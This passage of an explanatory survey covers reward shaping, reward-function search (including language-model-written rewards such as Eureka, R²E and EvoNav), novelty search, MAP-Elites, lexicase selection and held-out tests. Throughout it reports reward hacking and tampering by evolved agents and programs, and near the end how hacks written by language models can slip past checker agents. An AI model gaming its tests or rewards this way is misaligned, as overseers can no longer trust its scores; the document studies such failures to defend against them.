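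Episodes that end early also change the ranking. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the return then keeps the term γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on where the learner ended up. Suppose the simulator stops after five steps, the candidates start ten units from the food, γ is 0.9, and the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the food. A candidate that stands still gets a total shaping reward of 10 − 0.59 × 10 = 4.1, and one that ends seven units away gets 5.9, so selection can favour the one that moved.

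This guidance can lead selection to favour the wrong candidate, which is the usual risk of a proxy. If a wall blocks the direct route to the food, a candidate that runs straight at the wall and ends five units from the food gets 7.0, while one that takes the only open route and is still nine units away gets 4.7.

Grześ (2017) showed that a final potential of zero restores the guarantee, but it also removes the guidance. Another option is to use the scaling from the soccer team and keep the differences in final potential smaller than the reward for reaching the food. Any candidate that reaches the food then beats all those that don't, although the wall can still mislead selection until one does.

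A designer can also phase the bonuses out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that shrinks them during training so that only the original reward remains by the end. In an evolving population, this would correct the final ranking, but it would not bring back lineages that the bonuses had already eliminated.

### Rules that receive credit at every step

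A learning classifier system updates its rules during the episode, so shaping can affect them before the extra rewards cancel. Klassen shows that potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The best action in each state therefore stays the same, but a rule that covers several states averages over different values of Φ(s), so shaping can change which rules are fit.

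In the earlier delayed-reward example, the correct moves one and two steps from the food were worth 100 and 90, and walking into a tree when two steps from the food was worth 81. The overgeneral rule averaged 90.5, slightly more than its correct rival's 90. If the potential of each state equals its true value, which is the value of the correct move there, both correct moves are worth 0 and walking into the tree is worth 81 − 90 = −9. The overgeneral rule then averages −4.5, below its rival's 0.

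This is derived from the formula for shifted values, not from an experiment, and it assumes that the credit passed back to a rule matches the value of its action. If it does, the result holds at any distance from the food, because a correct move is always worth 0 and a wrong one is always worth less. A rule that is sometimes wrong therefore always averages less than a correct one, however often the system uses it in each state.

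Designers don't know the true values in advance, and if they did, they could usually work out the correct moves directly. But a rough guess may be enough. If the system uses the overgeneral rule equally often in both states, the rule is stronger only if the shifted values of the two correct moves differ by more than the reward lost through the error. In the example, the difference was 10 before shaping and the error loses 9, so a potential of just over a tenth of the true values is enough to bring the difference below 9.

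The guess has to be better farther from the food. Six steps away, the correct move is worth 59.05, and a wasted step reduces that by 5.9. The value next to the food is 40.95 higher, and the potential has to be at least 86% of the true values to bring this difference below 5.9. A bad guess can also create the problem where none existed, by making the shifted values of two similar states differ by more than the value lost through an error.

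The learner could use its own value estimates as the potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) tried this in reinforcement learning. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, it improved learning in some environments and worsened it in others. In a classifier system, the estimates would come from the same rules whose fitness they are supposed to correct. If an overgeneral rule already dominates a state, its inflated strength may distort the estimate for that state.

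ZCS also cannot handle values of zero or below. Lowering every potential except the final one by 100 would avoid this by raising all the action values by 100. The correct moves would then be worth 100, and the overgeneral rule would average 95.5. Rules far from the food would be as strong as rules close to it, which should reduce the loss of distant rules that Cliff and Ross observed. But ZCS would also choose the wasted step, worth 91, almost as often as the correct move. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for ordinary reinforcement learners, such a constant shift affects learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

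XCS could benefit by needing fewer rules. In the straight corridor where going east is always right, using the true values as the potential would make going east worth 0 in every cell, so a single rule could predict its value accurately.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a reinforcement learner with the potential as its starting values makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. But giving new rules suitable starting strengths won't provide the same benefit for the overgeneral rule, because it has one strength for both states. The effect of the starting strength would fade with experience, and the rule's strength would settle at 90.5 again.

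### Safe rewards that slow learning

Preserving the best policy does not guarantee that a learner will find it faster. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used reinforcement learning to train an agent, which could see only a small square around itself, to cross a nine-by-nine grid that contained a line of lava or a wall with a single opening. They compared no shaping, a potential based on the straight-line distance, a potential based on the shortest open route, and a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance with no penalty for increasing it, like the one for the bicycle. The table gives the average final success rate over ten runs.

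| Obstacle | Agent's view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-route potential | Bonus without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 7 × 7 | 76% | 61% | 93% | 0% |
| Lava | 5 × 5 | 71% | 71% | 89% | not tested |
| Wall | 7 × 7 | 100% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| Wall | 5 × 5 | 96% | 93% | 68% | not tested |

The bonus without a penalty prevented learning completely, and the agents went round in loops. The shortest-route potential sped up learning where the main difficulty was finding the opening in the lava. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit anywhere. With the wall and the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-route potential never learned, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not explain why.

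Potential-based shaping also made the agent die more often early in training. The potential has to be zero when an episode ends, even in lava, and it was negative in every other state, so stepping into lava earned an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus was about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best safe step earned about 0.12. With the larger view, the agent died in 53% of its early training episodes under this potential and in 23% without shaping. The bonus gives no advantage over a whole episode, but a learner that updates at every step can't recognize this until it discovers what the safe steps lead to.

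The same could happen in a classifier system, where a rule that sends the agent into lava would immediately gain strength. However, these experiments used neural networks on two small tasks, so they do not show how large the effect would be with evolving rules.

### The original reward's errors remain

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that potential-based shaping keeps the original reward's ranking of policies, even if the potential is wrong. It therefore doesn't correct an original reward that fails to express the goal. If that reward ranks a tall body that falls over above a careful walker, the shaped reward does too.

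Evaluation may not reveal the error either. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the usual practice of training on the original reward plus the bonuses but evaluating on the original reward alone. This detects a bicycle that circles to collect bonuses, because the bicycle never earns the reward for arriving, but it cannot detect a learner that exploits the original reward.

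An accurate potential may even lead the learner to such an exploit sooner. The office robot, for example, earns a point for each mess it cleans. If the potential of each state is its true value under that reward, states near a full wastepaper basket have a high potential, because the robot can tip the basket over and clean up the mess. The robot therefore earns a bonus for moving towards the basket.

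## Searching for a better reward function

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, so a designer who uses it still has to trust that reward. In another approach, the designer chooses how to score the learner over its whole life, and a search tries different rewards for it to learn from, including ones that change which policy is best. The search keeps the reward whose learner scores highest.

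### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this the optimal reward problem and take the idea from biology. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but an animal learns from feelings such as pain and the pleasure of eating or exploring, which evolved because they tended to help animals reproduce.

The definition starts with a learner A, a set R of reward functions it could learn from, and a distribution P of environments it might live in. If A learns from reward r in environment M, its life produces a history h, which contains everything it observes and does. A fitness function F gives each history a single number. The optimal reward is

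r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)],

where the average E covers both the choice of M from P and the chance events of a life in M. The learner sees only r. F decides which reward function the search keeps, so the candidates here are reward functions instead of controllers.

The set R includes a fitness-based reward, which directly rewards the learner for increases in F as they occur. By definition, r* is at least as good as this reward, and one of the experiments shows how much better it can be.

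A simulated bird lives in a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when both are on the same square. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a model of the grid and always takes the action that looks best according to that model. But the model treats the current observation as all that matters, so it has no record of which corridors the bird has just found empty. The search considers rewards of the form

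r = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards the bird for doing something it hasn't done recently. The table gives averages over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
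| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that learned from its own fitness did far worse than one that moved at random. After it found a worm, its model predicted food in the same place, where the next worm never appears, so the bird got stuck. The bird with the best reward had the same faulty model, but the second term of its reward made it worthwhile to move on.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared this bird with one that keeps track of the corridors it has checked. The bird that kept track ate a worm every 8.7 steps on average, and the other every 13.4. The reward made up for much of the missing memory, but not all. Walking into a wall also counts as an action the bird hasn't taken recently, which may explain some of the extra steps.

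### What kind of limitation makes a different reward useful

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) states that a reward other than the designer's own objective can help only if something prevents the learner from behaving as well as possible when it learns from that objective. If the learner has no such limitation in its environment, the optimal reward does exactly as well as the objective.

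Sorg and colleagues tested several such limitations. In one experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it sometimes needed eight steps to reach food. With a planning depth of eight or more, no other reward improved on the objective. With a depth of zero, the bird acted at random whatever the reward, so no reward helped. At the depths in between, a better reward helped considerably, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning. A better reward therefore helps only when the learner is limited but still capable enough to use it.

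Another bird had a faulty model of a dark room, in which it could not tell two squares apart. It kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward included a penalty for places where the model often made wrong predictions, so the bird took the longer route around the room. It ate 0.090 worms per step instead of 0.014, almost as many as a bird that always took the best such route.

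A learner's life may also be too short for it to finish learning, or its value estimates may be too coarse. In all these cases the learner is at fault. The search treats F as correct and finds a reward that suits one particular learner. A designer who later installs a better learner may have to search again. For example, a bird that remembers which corridors it has checked has no reason to vary its actions by walking into walls.

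A difference between reward and goal is therefore not always a fault. A reward usually serves both to evaluate behaviour and to guide it, and Bratman and colleagues separate these two uses. A reward used for evaluation has to express the goal, but the designer should judge a reward used only for guidance by the behaviour it produces. Over its life, the best bird received only about 60 points for eating (408.7 × 0.147), while a single unfamiliar action could earn almost one point. A designer who compared this reward with the goal by eye would probably have rejected it.

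Potential-based shaping could not have done the same for the bird, which needed a permanent change in behaviour, because the effect of such shaping fades as learning continues, as Singh and colleagues point out.

Many departures from the objective are still harmful. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tried 3,240 rewards on an animal that has to drink before it can eat. Fitness counted only eating. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the best penalty was only 0.04 on a reward scale from −1 to 1. Some other rewards made not being thirsty so attractive that the animal ate too rarely. This resembles the soccer player that stayed beside the ball, except that here the search could reject those rewards because their learners had low fitness.

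Searching for a reward takes time that the learner could have spent on planning. Bratman and colleagues counted this time in a test on a slightly larger grid. If the learner had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, it did better by using part of that time to find a good reward. With more time, it did better by planning further ahead with the original objective. In the board game Othello, searching for a reward as well as a move gave better play for the same computing time.

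### Evolving the reward

David Ackley and Michael Littman had already evolved something similar to a reward in 1991. Their simulated creatures inherited a neural network that evaluated situations, and learned how to act from its evaluations. Singh and colleagues note that this evolves secondary rewards directly. These are predictions of later reward, which a learner normally has to learn from experience.

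The search through 3,240 rewards tried every combination of a few fixed values. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced it with genetic programming, which evolves programs. Each program calculated a reward from the animal's hunger and thirst, and its fitness was how much the animal ate when learning from that reward. The evolved rewards beat the best of the 3,240 because evolution could use values between the fixed ones. Adding the animal's position as an input improved the result slightly, and adding up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search relatively little. The paper is a short report of early results on one small task.

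Eureka, introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write a batch of reward functions as code from a description of the task. It trains a policy with each one, picks the reward function whose policy does best, and asks the model to improve that function using feedback from training.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *R2E* that Eureka builds only on its latest batch of rewards, so a bad batch can set it back. Their system keeps the five best rewards found so far. It prompts a language model to try unusual rewards, to make the best one more stable, or to combine two good ones. It uses the first kind of prompt more at the start, then shifts towards the other two. Each run tests 80 rewards, in five rounds of 16, and scores each on how well a policy trained with it performs the task.

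The table shows their results on six simulated robots. Higher is better on every task, but the scales differ.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Eureka | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.33 | 6.59 | 7.26 |
| Anymal | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.014 |
| Quadcopter | −0.091 | −0.042 | −0.021 |
| AllegroHand | 11.4 | 19.2 | 23.4 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand | 6.9 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Chang and colleagues summarise these results on a scale where a reward for task success alone scores 0 and the hand-written reward scores 1. R²E averages 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. More than half of R²E's average comes from FrankaCabinet, where the hand-written reward did badly. Without that task, R²E averages 1.36 and Eureka 1.13. R²E also had the highest average success rate on eight tasks for two-handed robots.

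Training a policy for every candidate is expensive. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduce the cost by testing rewards cheaply at first. Their simulated robot has to cross a 12-metre square among up to 20 moving people. EvoNav keeps eight rewards, written as code by a language model, and revises them in three stages:

1. For ten generations, it scores each reward on stored trajectories, without training anything.
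2. For 16 rounds, it trains a small policy with each reward for 8,000 steps.
3. For three rounds, it trains a full policy with each reward for ten million steps.

The second stage therefore uses about a million training steps in total, and the third uses 240 million. Zhao and colleagues put the total cost at $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD, another method that uses a language model to write rewards.

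The table compares the resulting policies, which differ only in the reward they learned from. Intrusion is the share of time the robot spends where people are about to walk. In the varied crowd, people differ in size and speed and may change their destination on the way.

| Crowd | Reward | Success | Collisions | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.18 |
| Varied | Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.26 |
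| Varied | CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.20 |
| Varied | EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.71 |
| Fixed | Hand-written | 94.0% | 4.9% | 3.06 |
| Fixed | Eureka | 92.7% | 5.9% | 7.71 |
| Fixed | CARD | 94.3% | 4.7% | 7.47 |
| Fixed | EvoNav | 95.6% | 4.0% | 8.89 |

EvoNav had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions in both crowds, although it seems to have started from a poor reward. In the starting code that Zhao and colleagues print, the reward for an unfinished journey depends on the robot's distance from its starting point, not from the goal. A robot standing still ten metres from its start could earn 20 points on every step, while reaching the goal earns 10 points once. The final success rates suggest that the search removed this fault.

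### The outer score under selection

The search can correct a faulty reward only if the fault lowers the outer score. For example, a designer might search for a reward to train the two-legged robot, and score each candidate by how far the trained robot travels before it first falls. If no learner can walk yet, the search will favour rewards that teach the robot to dive. The search is now selecting on the outer score, which is itself a proxy, so a better search will find better ways to raise it.

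R²E's outer score on the Ant task is forward speed, much like the score that led Sims's creatures to grow tall and fall over. The Ant's body is fixed, which rules out that exploit. Increasing the search from 16 to 112 candidates raised the average score from 4.83 to 7.68, but speed does not show whether the robot moves in a way its designer would accept.

Chang and colleagues retrain policies from five random seeds with the winning reward before they report its score. This is a good way to remove the luck that helps a candidate win a large search. Retraining does not test whether the measures were well chosen, because their main comparisons use the same measures they used to select the rewards.

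EvoNav's first stage adds another proxy. At each moment in a stored scenario, it ranks ten trajectories twice, first by fixed rules that put success first, then progress, then collisions, and again by the total reward a candidate reward function would give them. The candidate's score is the average correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they always agree.

A reward can do well on this test and still fail in training. Suppose it gives a point for each step towards the goal and takes nothing away for steps back. If the stored robots all head roughly straight for the goal, those that get further earn more, so the two rankings can agree perfectly. But a learner trained on this reward can keep earning points by moving back and forth, like the bicycle rider that went in circles. The stored trajectories test the reward only on existing behaviour, while training searches for new behaviour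 that earns more. The second stage might catch the problem, unless 8,000 steps are too few for the small policy to learn to move back and forth.

Zhao and colleagues recognise that the method depends on the low-compute tests ranking rewards in roughly the same order as full training. They propose to check this with rank correlations between the stages, but they don't report the correlations. They show instead that the scores have similar distributions in each stage. This doesn't establish that the rankings agree, because the distributions could be identical even if the order of the rewards were reversed from one stage to the next.

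In the varied crowd, the success rate was 89.4% with the hand-written reward, 90.1% after the first stage, 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third. Most of the improvement came from the second stage, which trained small policies. The first stage's gain is close to the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that the correlation score picks better rewards. The third stage reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but the share of journeys that ran out of time rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

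The higher success rate came with more intrusion. Compared with the hand-written reward, EvoNav's reward nearly doubled intrusion in the varied crowd and almost tripled it in the fixed one. Eureka and CARD also had much higher intrusion than the hand-written reward. The robot's average distance from the nearest person also fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42 in the varied crowd.

EvoNav's final rewards produced more intrusion even though intrusion was measured during the search. The first stage's rules ignore it, but the later stages gave the language model each reward's intrusion figure, along with its success rate, journey time, path length and distance from people. The model used all of these to revise and rank the rewards, and was instructed to aim for socially considerate movement. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their results with a crowd in which the hand-written reward leads to intrusions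 and a collision, while EvoNav's robot keeps a safe distance. This example is not typical, because EvoNav's reward led to more intrusion on average over all the test journeys.

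## Changing the selection and the evaluation

A designer can also keep the reward and change which candidates the algorithm copies or how it tests them. These changes do not require a better description of the goal, which helps when nobody knows how to write one.

### Selecting for novelty

Researchers call a score deceptive if it leads selection into a dead end, as distance does when it favours the diving robot over the unsteady steppers. The term originally referred to problems in which small pieces of good solutions combine into a bad one. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use it for any problem whose score keeps a reasonable algorithm from reaching the goal in a reasonable time. They compare such a problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

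Their remedy, novelty search, ignores the score when it chooses parents and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses a description of behaviour, such as the spot where a robot ends up, and a way to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)] / k,

where μ₁ to μ_k are the k candidates with the most similar behaviour. They come from the current population and from an archive, which permanently stores every candidate whose novelty exceeded a threshold when it first appeared. The archive gives the search little reason to return to behaviour it left behind many generations ago.

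Suppose k is 3 and the designer averages the squared distances. A robot that ends in a crowded corner, 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 2. One that ends in an empty corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from its neighbours, has a novelty of about 122, even if the corridor leads away from the goal. Among walking robots, a dive is no longer novel by the hundredth time. Once the population has found the ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright to do something new.

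Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in two simulated mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Evolved neural networks steered a robot with six distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed towards the goal. One version of the algorithm selected robots that ended near the goal, another selected those that ended somewhere new, and a third selected at random. Each version was run 40 times in each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

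| Maze | Selection | Runs that solved it | Average robots tested before a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Closeness to the goal | 3 | not given |
| Hard | Random | 4 | not given |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better on a task much like the diving robot's. A two-legged robot had 15 simulated seconds to travel as far as possible, and the simulation stopped if it fell. Lehman and Stanley report that the controllers from novelty search walked significantly farther than those selected for distance.

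Novelty search prevents selection from exploiting the gap between goal and reward, though it does not narrow that gap. The designer still needs a test to recognise a solution. This was easy in the mazes, where any robot that ended within five units of the goal counted as a solution.

### When novelty is too easy

A common objection to novelty search is that a very large behaviour space always contains new but useless behaviours. Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze so that robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, not a significant difference.

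The number of measurements in the description matters less. Novelty search still solved the enclosed maze consistently when a robot's position was recorded 200 times per trial instead of once. It also worked with a crude description that distinguished only 16 areas, but needed about three times as many robots. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal worked much worse, with 11 successes in 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall can be equally far from the goal, so the search treats them as the same even if only one is on the right path.

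Lehman and Stanley think that long descriptions did no harm because their algorithm starts with small neural networks and therefore tries simple behaviours first. But *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation* (Nilsen, 2021) used the same algorithm to evolve agents in a small grid world, and described each agent by the list of its 100 moves, which allows 4¹⁰⁰ different lists. Novelty search found neither high-scoring agents nor agents that did the task as intended. Two lists can differ in most of their moves and still have the same effect on the world, for example if the agent spends the time pushing against different walls. In the maze, robots were described by their recorded positions, so a robot needed some skill at getting around walls to count as novel.

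Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty is itself a proxy for the intermediate steps that lead to a solution. A candidate exploits it by being different in ways that don't lead to one. If a simulator bug throws a robot through a wall, the robot lands somewhere new and novelty search rewards it, whether or not the goal lies in that direction. Novelty search may therefore uncover more bugs than a search for a high score.

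### Keeping good solutions of different kinds

Some algorithms combine novelty with the score. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. Candidates compete only within their cell, so a solution that meets the goal can survive even if an exploit in another cell scores higher.

Nilsen tested this in worlds where an agent can tamper with its own reward. In one of them, the agent is meant to push a diamond into a goal area. It earns 1 point for every time step the diamond is there and loses 1 for every rock in the area. Stepping on either of two special squares reverses the sign of one of these rewards. An agent that works as intended can earn 93 points in 100 steps, while the best tamperers earned more than 200. Nilsen also recorded how much reward each agent had earned in the intended way, and kept this second score hidden from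 the algorithms.

Each algorithm had ten runs of a million evaluations. When selection used reward alone, the best hidden score in the population fell to 0. MAP-Elites described agents by where the diamond and the three rocks ended up, and kept an agent with the best possible hidden score in all ten runs. Agents that leave only the diamond in the goal area compete with each other, and for them the special squares are a waste of time.

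In the other world, the agent should water tomato plants, but one square makes every plant look watered. Nilsen described agents by how many plants they watered and how many squares they visited. MAP-Elites kept some agents that tried to do the task, but it did not reliably find the best ones. Nilsen suggests that tampering can prevent agents from learning the intended behaviour. The way agents were described may also contribute to this. If two agents water the same number of plants and visit the same number of squares, the one that spends its remaining time on the deceptive square earns more reward, so MAP-Elites keeps it and discards the other.

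Even in the diamond world, the highest-scoring agents tampered. MAP-Elites keeps a non-tampering solution but does not identify it, so a designer who takes the top scorer will still get an exploit.

### Keeping several criteria apart

A designer might try to keep the steppers from being selected out by rewarding steps and time upright as well as distance. Designers usually combine such rewards in a weighted sum. The table uses made-up figures, with 1 point per centimetre, 10 per step and 1 per second upright.

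| Controller | Distance (cm) | Steps | Seconds upright | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diver | 40 | 0 | 1 | 41 |
| Stepper | 30 | 2 | 2 | 52 |
| Foot-tapper | 0 | 20 | 3 | 203 |
| Stander | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The stepper now beats the diver, but a robot that taps its feet on the spot beats both. Changing only the reward per step can't put the stepper first, because the reward would have to be more than 4.5 points for the stepper to beat the diver and less than about 1.6 for it to beat the foot-tapper.

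Pareto selection avoids weights by rejecting a candidate only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so all four controllers survive. But selection weakens quickly as criteria are added. If 100 candidates have independent random scores, about 5 survive with two criteria, 14 with three, and more than 90 with ten. Lehman and Stanley note that extra criteria can help a search leave a dead end, because progress may still be possible on one of them. However, several objectives can still lead a search away from the solution, and splitting one objective into several sometimes makes a problem harder.

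Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector and colleagues developed for evolving programs, puts the criteria in a new random order each time it selects a parent. It keeps the candidates that do best on the first criterion, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left. If several remain after the last criterion, it picks one at random. In the example, the diver, the foot-tapper and the stander each become the parent a third of the time. Tapping 2,000 times instead of 20 would not increase the foot-tapper's share.

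The stepper is never chosen, because it is not the best at anything. A common variant treats nearly equal scores as ties. If distances within 10 centimetres of the best count as equal, the diver and the stepper tie whenever distance comes first. The stepper then beats the diver on whichever criterion comes next, so it gets the third of selections that previously went to the diver.

Lexicase selection usually works with many tests rather than a few broad criteria, which helps it preserve rare abilities. Suppose there are ten tests, and 99 of 100 programs pass only the first nine while the other program passes only the tenth. Fitness-proportional selection picks that program about once in 900 draws. Lexicase selection picks it whenever the tenth test comes first, which is once in ten draws.

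Keeping criteria separate, instead of combining them in a weighted sum, narrows the gap between goal and reward only where the weights caused that gap. It doesn't stop a program that deletes the target files, because deleting them gives the program a perfect score on every test, so it wins whatever order the tests are used in.

AlphaEvolve users also have to choose weights. Bäuerle and colleagues quote a discussion in which a mathematician wanted to cut a set of edges with as few hyperplanes as possible. Counting hyperplanes did not measure progress towards a solution, so the mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team considered partial credit for cutting most of the edges. The mathematician warned that this score could be deceptive, because solutions that cut 99% of the edges are very different from those that cut them all. The team proposed a high penalty for missed edges, which would leave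 the search some freedom but still favour complete solutions.

### Tests that evolve with the solutions

Better tests can narrow the gap between true and measured fitness. Around 1990, Danny Hillis evolved the tests together with the solutions in a search for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions, each of which compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are out of order.

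Hillis evolved networks to sort 16 numbers. A network that sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list, so a complete test takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists. Repeating that test for every candidate was a lot of work, but a small fixed sample would favour networks that sort only the lists in the sample. Hillis therefore bred a second population, made up of small sets of test lists, and scored each set on how often the networks failed to sort its lists. As soon as many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it left more offspring. His best network needed 65 comparisons without the evolving tests and 61 with them. The best network designed by people needed 60.

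Lehman and Stanley count this among the impressive successes of coevolution, but they also list common failures. The two populations can settle into a mediocre stable state. They can cycle, for example if the tests stop checking for an old weakness and the networks develop it again. Or one population can get so far ahead that selection stops working on the other, for example if all the networks fail the tests and therefore score the same.

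A test population can also exploit its own score. If mazes score points when robots fail to solve them, the highest-scoring maze has a wall all around the goal. Hillis did not have this problem because every list can be sorted. In other tasks, the designer can reward a test for separating good candidates from bad ones. If a fraction p of the candidates pass a test and its score is p(1 − p), an impossible test scores zero and a test that half of them pass scores highest.

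Evolving the tests cannot correct a faulty check on the output. GenProg's program that always returned an empty list would pass any test that only checks whether the output is in order, whatever the input.

Evolution can also search for situations that defeat a finished system. Lehman describes a search that found varied images in a single run, all of which reliably fooled a vision neural network. Another search looked for hidden behaviour in the software that controls a car's door locks. He suggests using such searches to supplement a limited training set.

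### Noise and variation in the simulator

When the evaluator is a simulator, randomly varying its settings can stop candidates from relying on its details. Suppose one gait covers 400 centimetres at a single value of floor friction and no distance at any other, while another covers 250 centimetres on any floor. The first gait scores higher in a simulator set to that one value. If the friction varies between ten equally likely values, including that one, the first averages 40 centimetres and the second still averages 250.

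In the mid-1990s, Nick Jakobi and his colleagues evolved controllers to make a small wheeled robot avoid obstacles or move towards a light. They varied the amount of noise in the simulator and then ran the controllers on the real robot. The robot's behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. Too much simulated noise can cause failures because a controller can come to depend on large random disturbances, for example to get out of corners, and then get stuck in a real room where they are smaller.

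Jakobi later argued that a simulator can leave out a lot of detail if the designer knows which parts of it to trust. The simulator should model a few features of the real world reasonably well and vary everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that relied on a varying feature would then do badly in most trials, so selection would favour controllers that use only the trusted features.

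Varying the conditions between trials narrows the gap between measured and true fitness, but only for features that the designer thinks of varying. Feldt's aircraft brake controllers scored perfectly because very large forces overflowed to zero in the simulator. Changing the aircraft's weight or speed from trial to trial would not have exposed this, because a controller that brakes hard enough can trigger the overflow every time.

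### Held-out tests and why they wear out

A held-out test is one that selection never uses. The designer evolves candidates on one set of tests and then measures the winner on another, which shows how much of its score depended on the particular tests. Held-out tests do not reveal errors in the measure itself, such as the error that favours the dive.

Once the designer uses held-out scores to choose among candidates, the optimizer's curse applies to those scores too. Suppose many candidates each solve 70% of all possible tasks, and their held-out scores differ only by chance. The table shows the average held-out score of the highest-scoring candidate.

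| Candidates compared | 100 held-out tests | 10,000 held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 77% | 70.7% |
| 100 | 81% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 71.5% |

A designer who tries 100 versions of an algorithm on 100 held-out tests and reports the best score will overstate that version's success rate by about 11 percentage points, even though no candidate was evolved on those tests. With 10,000 tests, the error is about a tenth as large.

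Selecting repeatedly on a held-out score makes it less reliable than selecting once, because each round builds on the last. Suppose a candidate stores answers to a held-out set of 100 yes-or-no questions, and half of them are right. If a search flips each answer in turn and keeps the change only when the score rises, the candidate scores 100% after one pass but is no better at answering any other question. An evolutionary loop that uses the held-out score to choose parents works in much the same way. A designer who rewrites the fitness function after each check of the held-out score also passes information about those tests to the search, though more slowly.

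The simplest protection is to use a held-out set once, at the end. If the designer needs to check it more often, larger sets and rounded scores reveal less each time. If a program can generate tests, using new ones each time is even better, provided they don't share a pattern, such as the alternating food and poison that Ellefsen and his colleagues found in their own experiment.

### Looking for hacks

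The hacks that language models write prompted two kinds of automatic check, one on the experiment before it starts and one on each candidate.

AlphaEvolve's critique agent is a language model that examines the experiment's setup, including the evaluation function. Its prompt lists patterns that the development team had seen lead to reward hacks. The check runs while the user tests the setup on a small scale, because a full experiment takes thousands of calls to a language model and can last for days. If the user closes a loophole that the agent finds, the gap between goal and reward narrows before selection begins.

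Bäuerle and colleagues say the critique agent was effective at finding common hacks, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates and describe the evidence for their tools as limited. To deal with hacks the agent missed, users started a short exploratory run, watched how it developed, and restarted with a corrected setup. They mostly judged progress from score charts and pictures of the results, since a single program could be more than 1,000 lines long.

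Vesper uses a second agent to check candidate programs and keeps flagged ones out of the parent pool. This can prevent programs that exploit the faulty measure from producing offspring, but it doesn't correct the measure.

The check uses part of the token budget (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). With the larger model and the same number of tokens, Vesper produced about a quarter fewer candidates with the check than without it. With the smaller model, the check flagged nothing, and the best scores were lower than without it. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the reduced number of candidates, but the runs with the check produced only 3% to 8% fewer, so chance differences between runs seem at least as likely an explanation.

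They report how many candidates the second agent flagged, but not how many of those were real hacks or how many hacks it missed. Even a low miss rate can let a hack into the parent pool. In the runs without the history, the agent flagged an average of 26 candidates per run. If every flag was correct and the agent caught 95% of all hacks, it would have missed about 1.4 per run. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one hack entered the pool in a given run is roughly three in four.

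If the checker misses a hack by chance, it will probably catch the program's offspring, since it examines each one separately. But if it can't detect that type of hack at all, it will pass the offspring too, and selection will fill the population with hacks that it can't detect. The check has then in effect become part of the fitness function. Ofria's digital organisms evolved this way when they stopped copying themselves in the environment that tested their speed.

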